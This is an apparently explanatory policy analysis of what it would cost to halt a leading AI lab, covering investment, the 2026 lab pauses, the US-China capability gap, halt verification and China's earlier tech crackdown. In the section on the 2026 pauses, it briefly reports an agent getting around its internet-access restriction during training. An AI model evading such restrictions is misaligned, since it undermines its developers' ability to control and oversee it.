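Some evidence suggests that business customers do switch AI providers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that OpenAI's share of business AI use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose to 32%. It gives no source for these figures, and new customers may account for much of the change. The shift also took two years, while a deployment halt could leave customers only hours to switch. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges, which probably make leaving easier than a fixed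 subscription would. If rivals ran short of computing power, OpenAI's idle data centres could in principle supply some, but only if their owners could quickly rent them to someone else.

### Investment and share prices

A halt could do more damage by cutting investment than by reducing sales. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to the Financial Times' count after first-quarter results. Much of it is for AI data centres. If a government stopped all frontier training indefinitely, some of these projects would no longer be needed, and builders and equipment makers would lose the orders.

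Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. A halt would probably have reduced growth by less than 92%. Furman thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, perhaps enough to replace half of the boom's contribution. The United States also imports many of the chips, which limits the direct loss to domestic producers. If the halt covered only training, labs would still need data centres to run their existing models.

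The labs have committed in advance to pay for much of this capacity. Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. These would cost about $1.7 billion a week if spread evenly over ten years, more than the company earned in the third quarter. Many of the payments are probably due later, as new facilities open, but a lab that could not sell its models or raise money would eventually default on them. Its losses would then spread to cloud companies and their lenders.

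A few weeks without sales would be unlikely to exhaust Anthropic's cash. Its operating loss in the first half of 2026 was only $693 million, so its costs were close to its revenue. It then raised $81 billion in its November share sale, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Without any revenue, that would cover about 60 weeks of costs at third-quarter levels. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts.

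A halt could reduce household spending by lowering share prices. The largest technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, and Anthropic is now nearly as valuable as some of them. It was worth about $1.63 trillion on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Between 19 November, its first day of trading, and 25 November, its shares fell from a high of $115.10 to a low of $73.85, a paper loss of about $550 billion. No halt caused this fall, and the shares recovered within days. By a common rule of thumb, households cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If the fall had lasted and Americans had owned all the shares, it would have reduced spending by about $16 billion a year, or 0.05% of the economy.

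A wider fall would cost more, and AI shares were already under strain. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by just over 7% between 6 and 26 October. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes the selling to rising borrowing costs and doubts about whether AI spending will pay off. If an official ordered a halt during such a slump, voters would probably blame that official for all of it, because they can connect a halt order to a date and a name much more easily than they can connect a change in bond yields to either.

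### The dispute over a federal backstop

The government could also make a halt more expensive for itself by guaranteeing the labs' debts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government should "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans. A federal guarantee lets a company borrow more cheaply because lenders know that taxpayers will cover a default. Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble* (2025) describes the public-relations crisis that followed and Friar's retraction. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks, replying for the White House, ruled out a bailout but said he didn't think anyone had asked for one.

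The sums help explain the reaction. OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to cloud computing and was forecasting a 2028 operating loss of $74 billion, about three-quarters of its projected revenue that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025). A few weeks later, Amodei said that some competitors, which he did not name, were taking unwise risks, and warned that a company that overestimated demand for computing could go bankrupt. Anthropic, his own company, has since taken on commitments worth more than half of OpenAI's total at the time.

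A government guarantee of a lab's loans would shift lenders' losses from a halt to the Treasury. If the government had guaranteed $100 billion of loans, and a halt led to a default in which lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the Treasury would owe $60 billion. The official considering the halt would then have a budget problem as well as a safety problem, much like the thrift regulators whose insurance fund could not pay for the closures they needed. Sacks left these losses with investors by refusing a guarantee. But a government gives up little by refusing a bailout when no lab is failing. It might change its mind when losses were imminent, like the government in Agur's model, particularly if its own order had caused them.

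### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped parts of their work for weeks. In August OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI also held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and six days later it began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

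A second, broader pause followed in September, after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Shelving a new model takes nothing away from existing customers, but the company forgoes whatever they would have paid for the improvement.

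Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which its models practise tasks, for several weeks over the summer. Its revenue still rose by nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, after rising sharply in the second quarter despite the June order that took two models offline. But revenue can rise despite a costly interruption if demand is growing fast enough, and a pause in training would reduce sales only months later.

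On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay that moves the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and that no incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing, but Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

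Neither company has published the cost of a pause, but Anthropic's growth rate allows a rough estimate for the six-week delay. If revenue keeps growing by 50% a quarter and all of that growth depends on new models, the delay would eventually leave revenue about 17% below where it would have been. At third-quarter revenue levels, that is about $220 million a week, compared with $1.3 billion a week for a halt on all sales. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic kept gaining customers with its existing models, and larger if rivals took customers during the delay.

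Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that the delay cost little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global stock indexes. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributes the rise to a general recovery in AI stocks. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares during its pauses, so there is no market reaction to measure.

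Tech Trenches also argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the products Anthropic was about to sell came out on time. If so, the delay may have cost less than the company implied. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing when this hurt it in the short term, but says that at other times it has not.

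These pauses are reasonably good evidence that a lab can stop some training for a few weeks without serious harm to itself or its customers. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a halt order. A company can pause when it has other work for its staff and chips, exempt the projects it values most and resume when it likes. We also see only the pauses that companies thought they could manage. An order might come just before a major release, forbid the work a lab most wants to continue and last longer than its managers planned for. It could also frighten customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government restrictions could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their eventual outcome.

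A lab that pauses alone may lose customers to its competitors. An order that applies to every American lab would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, so each company would avoid many of the losses in the estimate above, though customers would still have to wait longer for better models.

### Does waiting raise the price?

Barnett argues that the cost of restraint will grow as businesses, armed forces and individuals come to depend on AI. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse and worries that AI companies will gain political influence as they grow. Investors are also building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, so a later halt would strand more capital.

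Anthropic's growth supports the argument. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, and it took in about that much every two days in the third quarter of 2026. Its number of large customers has grown more than twelvefold in a year. If a halt came, its computing commitments, nearly all for capacity it expects to need as it grows, would be among the stranded capital that Barnett describes.

However, dependence on AI can grow while dependence on any one lab falls. The Tech Portal reports, without giving a source, that OpenAI had half of business AI use in 2023 but that no lab had more than a third in 2025. If so, any one lab would be easier to replace. Growing use directly raises the cost of withdrawing a model, but a training halt leaves existing models in use, so the cost of that halt rises mainly with the amount investors have staked on the next model. Barnett accepts that job losses or misuse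 of AI could weaken public support for continued development.

A halt can become more worthwhile even as its cost rises, if the harm it would avoid grows by more. In the earlier invented example, a halt avoided an expected harm of 2 at a social cost of 1. If greater dependence on AI doubled the cost to 2 while more capable models tripled the harm avoided to 6, society would gain 4 from the halt instead of 1. An official might still find the halt harder to order, because people would notice the lost service at once but might never see the harm they were spared.

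To judge how fast the economic cost of a halt is rising, a regulator would learn more from how many hospitals, banks and other large users have tested a second supplier, and how long switching would take them, than from revenue and customer counts, which cannot settle the question.

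## Would halting one leading American lab shift the balance with China?

If officials halted one American lab, most of its customers could move to another American lab. Officials who oppose slowing down worry that the customers would move to a Chinese lab instead, or that Chinese developers would use the time to overtake the United States. Scott Kupor is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the federal AI task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. In a CNBC interview on 12 October, reported by MeriTalk, he said "there is no magical kill switch" that would keep adversaries from advancing the technology if the United States slowed down.

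The strongest version of the argument that a halt would help China is that an American order binds only firms within reach of American law, and Chinese labs are less than a year behind. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that superhuman AI programmers would be a "gigantic strategic advantage" for whoever controlled them. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, developers in both countries also report that their models already speed up their own research, so a country that gets ahead might pull further ahead, and even a short delay could then do lasting harm.

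This argument combines three claims: that China would catch up, that this would give it a military or economic advantage, and that the United States could not easily recover what it had lost. All three are more plausible for a long national halt than for a halt of one lab. Kupor was warning against slowing AI development in general. In the same interview, he said the government should be able to check companies' safety claims and pursue enforcement.

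### How far behind is China?

The capability gap is the time by which one country's best models trail another's on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American.

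The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score and gives more weight to the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Open-weight developers seem to do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far behind they are.

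The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. At the index's longer-run rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months, so the four-month lag implies that the leading models have recently improved faster.

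Two government bodies have tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and they disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up. The UK's AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute estimated the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so it was shrinking on these tasks.

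CAISI, the American testing body, reported on 1 May 2026 that the same model was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. CAISI used nine tests in five fields, including hacking, programming and mathematics. takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026) points out that two of the nine are private, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result, and that DeepSeek did worst on those two. DeepSeek scored about 32% on one set of hacking challenges, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 90% on a public test of graduate-level science, one point below Claude Opus 4.6.

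Private tests also have an advantage because developers cannot train for them. But CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, and The Decoder notes that an independent index by the firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap.

The newest estimates of the gap are larger. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and the leading American model scored 65. Part of that difference comes from a change in the index. On an earlier version, GLM-5.3 scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

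Some much smaller figures measure the gap in performance, not how long China would need to catch up. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference at about 3%. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Stanford's AI Index found the gap had nearly closed on Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, but a small difference in users' preferences can hide a large difference on hard tasks.

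Most serious estimates put the American AI lead over China at four to nine months, and six or seven is a reasonable guess for late 2026. That lead could survive a short delay but not a long one.

### Chips and computing capacity

The American lead in computing power is probably larger than the lead in models. *US vs China*, an anonymous compilation, cites Epoch data from March 2025 showing computing capacity equivalent to 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 110,000 in China. The data are old and covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. But even if the true ratio was half as large, the United States had almost four times as much capacity as China.

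Export controls help to preserve this lead. The Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent capacity to Chinese companies. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to chips from China's Huawei, but figures from Tom's Hardware suggest that Huawei's next chip will do roughly a twentieth as many calculations per second as Nvidia's Rubin. China could compensate by using more chips, if it could make enough.

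If the government halted any American lab, these controls would stay in force and the lab's idle chips would still be off limits to Chinese companies. However, American labs' greater computing power has not given them a commanding lead in models. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes it as puzzling that these labs have so many more resources and still "can't seem to pull away".

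### Removing one lab

In September 2026 Epoch's index put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and the best model from any other American lab at 165. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and another of its estimates is about 15. If officials had withdrawn Astra, the setback to the best American model would have been:

setback in weeks = difference in score ÷ points gained per year × 52 = 2 ÷ 14 × 52 ≈ 7

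A rate of 15 points a year gives almost the same answer. If China was seven months behind, its gap with the best remaining American model would have shrunk to about five and a half months. Two points is also a modest difference in ability. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, so a two-point gain would mean a model could complete tasks about a third longer.

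The leading scores have risen since September. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts the top score at 174, a gain of seven points in about three months, or twice the earlier rate. At that pace, a two-point lead would equal less than four weeks. But a few new models are weak evidence of a lasting speedup, so it is safer to keep the older rate, at which each point of lead equals three to four weeks. At the older rate, halting the leader would again lose about seven weeks if it were two points ahead, or about 15 weeks if it were four points ahead.

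A lead of 15 weeks would be unusual. GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Globaia counts 12 times that the lead has passed from one lab to another since GPT-4's release, or about once every three or four months.

The lead on the Artificial Analysis index was still changing in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second that month. Meta also ranked above every Chinese developer. Officials would therefore have had to withdraw the models of at least four American companies before a Chinese model led the index.

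The calculation uses one index and counts only models Epoch has been able to test. A general score can also miss a specialised strength. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model, which the company has restricted to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser in tests. If no other American lab had a comparable model, halting OpenAI could set the United States back further in cyber security than in general ability.

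### Halting every lab, or the data centres

If officials stopped training at every American lab, no domestic rival could take over the work, and Chinese developers could keep improving their models. The table shows how three possible halts would change the gap between American and Chinese models, assuming that China keeps its present pace and that American labs resume at their old pace.

| Halt | If China is 4 months behind | If China is 7 months behind | If China is 9 months behind |
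|---|---|---|---|
| The leading lab, when its lead is seven weeks | China about 2½ months behind | China about 5½ months behind | China about 7½ months behind |
| Training at all American labs for six weeks | China about 2½ months behind | China about 5½ months behind | China about 7½ months behind |
| Training at all American labs for a year | China 8 months ahead | China 5 months ahead | China 3 months ahead |

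By this measure, removing the leading lab does about as much harm as a six-week national pause. Stopping all American training for a year would put China ahead by any of these estimates, and Kupor's warning fits that case well. But China might slow down, because some of its progress may depend on American models, which would have stopped improving.

An order to shut data centres would stop them running existing models as well as training new ones, and would affect every company that rented capacity there. It would also reduce America's largest advantage, its computing capacity. But in the March 2025 data, officials could have shut down more than 80% of American capacity before it fell to the Chinese level, and closing one lab's sites would remove far less than that.

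### What would China gain by catching up?

Even if Chinese and American models scored equally on tests, a country with several times the computing power could do more work with them because it could run more copies. Armed forces also need time to build a model into planning, intelligence and cyber operations, so China might gain little military advantage from matching the best American model for a few weeks. The danger would be greater if a model gave its owner an immediate capability, such as finding flaws in software faster than defenders could fix them.

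China could gain economically sooner. Chinese open-weight models are often cheaper than American ones. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built its own coding model on a Chinese one. After a deployment halt, some of the lab's customers would probably turn to Chinese models too, especially those that cared more about price than quality. But businesses can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so its developer may gain users without earning much from them.

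If the United States and China improved at the same speed after a halt, a seven-week setback would stay at seven weeks. It could grow if AI sped up AI research, because the country with the better models would also improve them faster. But after a one-lab halt, the United States would still have the better models. Compounding progress therefore strengthens the case against a long national halt much more than the case against halting one lab.

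Past changes in the lead offer only limited reassurance. American labs regularly overtake one another, so the loss of one leader is usually temporary. But no Chinese model has led Epoch's index since 2023, so there is no evidence of how quickly the United States would regain the lead if one did.

### Objections to the seven-week estimate

The halted lab may have a better model that it has not released. Suppose its best internal model scores five points above its public one, while the nearest rival's scores three points above. A public lead of two points would then mean a real lead of four, and the setback would be about 15 weeks instead of seven. The public lead could also overstate the real one, if the rival's unreleased model is the bigger improvement. Officials could find out by requiring several labs to disclose their internal test results.

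A deployment halt would let the lab keep improving its unreleased models, while a training halt or a ban on internal use would affect them directly. The calculation assumes something close to the worst case, in which the country loses all use of the leading model and the lab produces no successor.

If a lab closed, its researchers and computing capacity could move to other American companies. The national setback would then be shorter than the index suggests, though new teams take time to form and chips may be tied up in contracts. The move would also weaken the safety case for the halt, because the same people might soon build a similar model elsewhere. Barnett also raises the possibility that researchers would move to countries that are hard to monitor. A longer halt would make this more likely.

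Military users may depend on one lab even if the wider economy does not. Replacing a model on a classified network could take much longer than seven weeks, because the new one would need security approval and testing. Trump's order in February that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models suggests that his administration thought the government could manage without one supplier, but it does not prove that replacing the models was easy. An order halting a lab could exempt military use for a limited time, but this would make little sense if the danger was that the model might escape human control.

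Leaving the lab alone could also help China. Barnett puts the size of the largest open models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at about one terabyte. A thief could copy that much data over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. If Chinese agents stole the best American model, China would close the gap in models at once, although it would still need chips to run the stolen model. Halting a badly protected lab before it trained a more powerful model could therefore preserve more of the American lead than it gave up, but it would not protect the models the lab already had.

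Chinese developers can also learn from American models without stealing them, through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of better ones. Many in the industry believe that Chinese labs have relied heavily on this, though several of those labs deny it. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and Tom's Hardware expects such defences to widen the gap. If Chinese labs do rely heavily on distillation, withdrawing a leading American model would slow them as well as American customers. Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main reason for China's progress, so officials should not count on this effect.

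After these adjustments, seven weeks still seems a fair central estimate of the delay for a lab with a small lead, but the delay could be several months for a lab with a large hidden lead. In the earlier model of an official's decision, this delay is part of the social cost of a halt. It would outweigh a small safety benefit, but hardly a substantial chance of catastrophe. An official who cites China as a reason to oppose any halt, regardless of its length or how many labs it covers, is probably overstating that cost.

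### The US–China dialogue

The competition argument is much weaker if China halts too. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, but called the first an AI dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt the term itself. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, and neither commits either country to limit or halt anything.

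According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the US-China communication channel on AI incidents and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The next round of talks was due in November, but neither government appears to have published any results from it.

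Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree when to notify each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one reason to do so. A working channel could make a halt slightly less risky, because officials could explain the purpose of the halt and ask whether Chinese labs had seen the same problem, although they would not learn through it whether those labs had stopped.

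Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the U.S.-China relationship can support much more than this for now. He points out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has a reason to keep going. The United States has a similar reason to protect its lead.

### Could the two countries verify a matched halt?

A matched halt would need evidence that large training runs had stopped in both countries. Barnett's plan would ban training above a set amount of computing and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Monitors would have to tell training apart from ordinary use of models, preferably without seeing companies' secrets. It helps that most AI computing power is in relatively few large sites and that a handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced chips.

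Military data centres would be harder to monitor. Neither country is likely to welcome foreign inspectors there, and each might suspect the other of using them to train models. The count of chips could also miss smuggled ones. If the two governments did not trust the monitoring devices, each could switch off chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing models too.

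A halt of a few weeks would be easier to check than one of several years. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips now might need about 33,000 a year from now at the slow end of that range, and fewer than 1,700 at the fast end. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites. Barnett therefore thinks a halt of more than a few months would also require governments to restrict some AI research, which is harder to observe than a data centre.

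Neither the United States nor China could prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because it might have kept a copy. A halt by both countries would work best if it began before either had trained such a model, since inspectors would otherwise have to monitor even small groups of chips.

Chinese developers have at least some reason to want limits of their own. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's cyber risks. One company's delay is much less than a national halt, but Beijing has stopped some of its leading technology companies before, so it could probably enforce its side of an agreement if it chose to make one.

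## What did it cost China to halt its own leading companies?

Between November 2020 and April 2022, Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale, ordered app stores to remove the country's main ride-hailing app, and went more than eight months without licensing a new video game. These measures blocked a listing, new users and new products but let the companies keep operating and serving most of their existing customers, so they resemble a training halt more than a deployment halt. Investors still lost hundreds of billions of dollars. When a new gaming rule caused a much smaller loss in 2023, the official responsible reportedly lost his post.

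### Ant Group

Jack Ma founded Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay. In 2020 the app had 711 million monthly users. Ant also used it to arrange loans, collecting fees while banks and other partners supplied much of the money. Gulf News' *Is Jack Ma back?* reports that on 24 October 2020 Ma told bankers and officials in Shanghai that Chinese lenders had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulation was holding back innovation.

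Ant was due to start trading on 5 November. McGregor (2020), in *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*, noted that the listing would have made Ant more valuable than any of China's four big state banks. But regulators summoned Ma and his executives and issued draft rules requiring online lenders to fund a much larger share of their loans themselves, according to BOFIT (2020), a Bank of Finland research institute. On 3 November the exchange suspended the listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the meeting and the changing rules as reasons why Ant might no longer qualify, and does not accuse Ant of breaking any law.

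Ant was then forced to restructure, and in January 2023 Ma's share of the votes in the company fell from more than half to about 6%. That July, regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) for violations including breaches of consumer-protection law. They also told it to close a medical-aid service, according to *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (Xu, 2023).

Ant's estimated value fell from $280 billion in 2020 to about $79 billion in 2023, according to The Business Times' *Ant International considers raising US$1 billion to boost growth*. The suspension did not cause all of this loss. The higher estimate depended on Ant continuing to lend mostly other people's money, and the new rules would have reduced its value even if the listing had gone ahead. In that case, the new shareholders would have borne part of the loss. Ant has since recovered enough to attract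 outside money again. Its international business raised about $1.2 billion in July 2026, the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* reported.

### Didi

Chinese regulators acted against the ride-hailing company Didi after it raised $4.4 billion in a New York share sale on 30 June 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had allegedly warned Didi up to three months earlier to delay the listing. CSIS's *Beijing's Tech Sector Crackdown Sends a Clear Warning to Companies Going Global* explains that Didi went ahead because it had received no direct order and its investors were pressing for a sale. Fortune (2021) reported that the CAC technically had no power to block an overseas listing.

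Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, citing risks to national data security. It barred Didi from signing up new users and, within days, ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi's shares fell by as much as 30%, a loss of about $22 billion. The Economist's *Didi's removal from China's app stores marks a growing crackdown* reports that Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and Kuaishou, which the order did not cover, lost a combined $60 billion in market value the next day.

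In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.03 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), more than 4% of its annual revenue, and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each. The CAC listed 16 violations, such as collecting too much facial-recognition data from passengers, in a statement translated by Webster (2022). It also accused Didi of handling data in ways that seriously affected national security, but kept the details secret. Didi had left the New York Stock Exchange the previous month. It resumed signing up new users in January 2023.

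### Video games

Publishers in China need a licence for each new game from the National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA). The agency stopped issuing licences after July 2021 and resumed in April 2022. It never formally announced the freeze or gave a reason for it. At the end of August 2021, to prevent addiction, it also limited under-18s to one hour of online play a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Neither measure included a fine.

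The limits on play cost publishers little, because players under 16 brought in only about 3% of Tencent's gaming receipts in China. The licence freeze probably cost more. The industry's association reported that domestic game sales fell by about 10% in 2022 and rose by about 14% in 2023, although lockdowns and weak consumer spending also hurt sales in 2022. Large publishers could keep earning from their existing hits, while a small studio waiting for its first licence had nothing to sell. A long training halt could favour established AI labs over newcomers in the same way.

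### How much damage did the crackdown do?

By July 2021, China's largest technology companies had lost more than $800 billion in market value since a peak in February, according to finews.asia. Some of that fall might have happened anyway after a steep rise. The $60 billion lost on the day after the Didi order is better evidence of what government action cost, because the pandemic and the property market changed little overnight.

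The fines on Alibaba, Didi, Ant, Meituan and Tencent were small by comparison, at about 40 billion yuan ($6 billion). The money went to the state, so the country as a whole did not lose it. Some of the fall in share prices was also a transfer. Regulators fined Alibaba for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform, and when it stopped, merchants and rival platforms presumably gained some of what its shareholders lost.

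Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, examined 168 Chinese industries before and after February 2021, when China adopted antitrust guidelines for online platforms. Alibaba, Tencent or one of four other large platforms had a major presence in 41 of the industries. Compared with the other 127, these industries had 22.66% fewer monthly venture investments and 17.37% fewer new firms after the guidelines.

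Most of the investment gap came from growth in the other industries. In the working-paper version, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), investments in the average exposed industry fell from 3.43 a month to 3.08, a change that could be due to chance. The average for the other industries rose from 3.84 to 5.18. Rong and colleagues found no sign that investors had moved their money abroad. But if investors moved it from shopping apps to other Chinese industries, the gap would overstate the loss to the country.

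The study can separate the effects of the crackdown from those of the property slump fairly well. The investment gap opened in February 2021, and the working paper's estimate rises from 27% to 33% when it covers only the six months on either side. That period ended before the property developer Evergrande's troubles became a national crisis. The pandemic is harder to rule out as a cause. The method removes shocks that hit every industry equally, but lockdowns gave online shopping and games an unusual boost in 2020 that might have faded in 2021 without any new rules. The study also cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the actions against Ant, Didi and the game publishers, and it ends in January 2022.

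The evidence on jobs at the large platforms is weaker. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi laid off thousands of people in 2022, and The Star's *Xi's tech crackdown fuels another crisis* (2022) attributed the cuts to the new regulations. But the economy was slowing for other reasons, and some companies that regulators had not directly targeted also cut staff, according to South China Morning Post's *China 2021 tech crackdown*. A state-backed institute credited the platforms with creating millions of jobs for video bloggers, writers and online sellers during the pandemic, though many were probably less secure than the jobs lost.

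In another part of the crackdown, the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in July 2021. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares cities with more and fewer school-age children, since those with more children had larger tutoring markets. For every 10,000 additional children, a city lost about 50 more education job openings a month. Huang and colleagues estimate that the country lost more than three million openings in four months. This figure is a rough extrapolation from the differences between cities, and it counts advertised jobs, not people dismissed. Arts and sports training, which the government had encouraged, also shrank, partly because the same people often owned both kinds of business.

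The long-run cost of the crackdown is unknown. It did not stop Alibaba and ByteDance from competing in AI. Both were subject to the 2021 guidelines and are now among China's leading AI developers, and Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing grew by 53% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But China is six or seven months behind the United States, and the gap might have been smaller without the crackdown.

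### The retreat

By mid-2023 the government was trying to win investors back. When regulators announced the fine on Ant in July, Alibaba's New York shares rose by more than 6% because investors took it as a sign that the crackdown was ending (Bloomberg, 2023). The regulators announced a shift to "normalised supervision" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

On 22 December 2023, the NPPA published draft rules to curb spending on video games. Tencent lost more than $40 billion in market value, Lim (2023) reported, and at one point Tencent and its rival NetEase had together lost almost $80 billion. The next day, the agency promised to "carefully study" the public's views, and on Christmas Day it approved more than 100 new games, according to Fortune (2024). In January it took the draft off its website.

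Feng Shixin lost his post within days of the draft. He headed the publishing unit of the Communist Party's Publicity Department, which oversees the NPPA. Ye (2024), citing five unnamed sources, reported for Reuters that the authorities had removed him. South China Morning Post's *Chinese video gaming official steps down after market rout* also cited unnamed sources but said he had "stepped down". Neither report had official confirmation, and he may have left for some other reason. If the reports are right, an official can lose his job over a costly rule even where no voter or donor can punish him.

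The size of investors' losses does not explain which official suffered for them. Investors lost about ten times as much in the first half of 2021, yet Zhuang Rongwen, who led the CAC when it acted against Didi, was still in charge of it when Feng left. This is probably because China's leaders wanted the earlier crackdown but by late 2023 wanted growth. In the model of an official's decision, the political cost of an order depends on what the official's superiors want at the time, and Feng may have misjudged what his wanted.

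### Why did the government accept these costs?

Financial risk explains the rules imposed on Ant better than it explains their timing. A company that earns fees on loans but bears few of the losses has a reason to lend too freely, and regulators in many countries would want it to put up more of its own money. But Ant had been lending this way for years, and regulators could have published the rules well before the listing. They acted ten days after Ma criticised them in public. The Wall Street Journal reported that month, citing unnamed Chinese officials, that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the listing.

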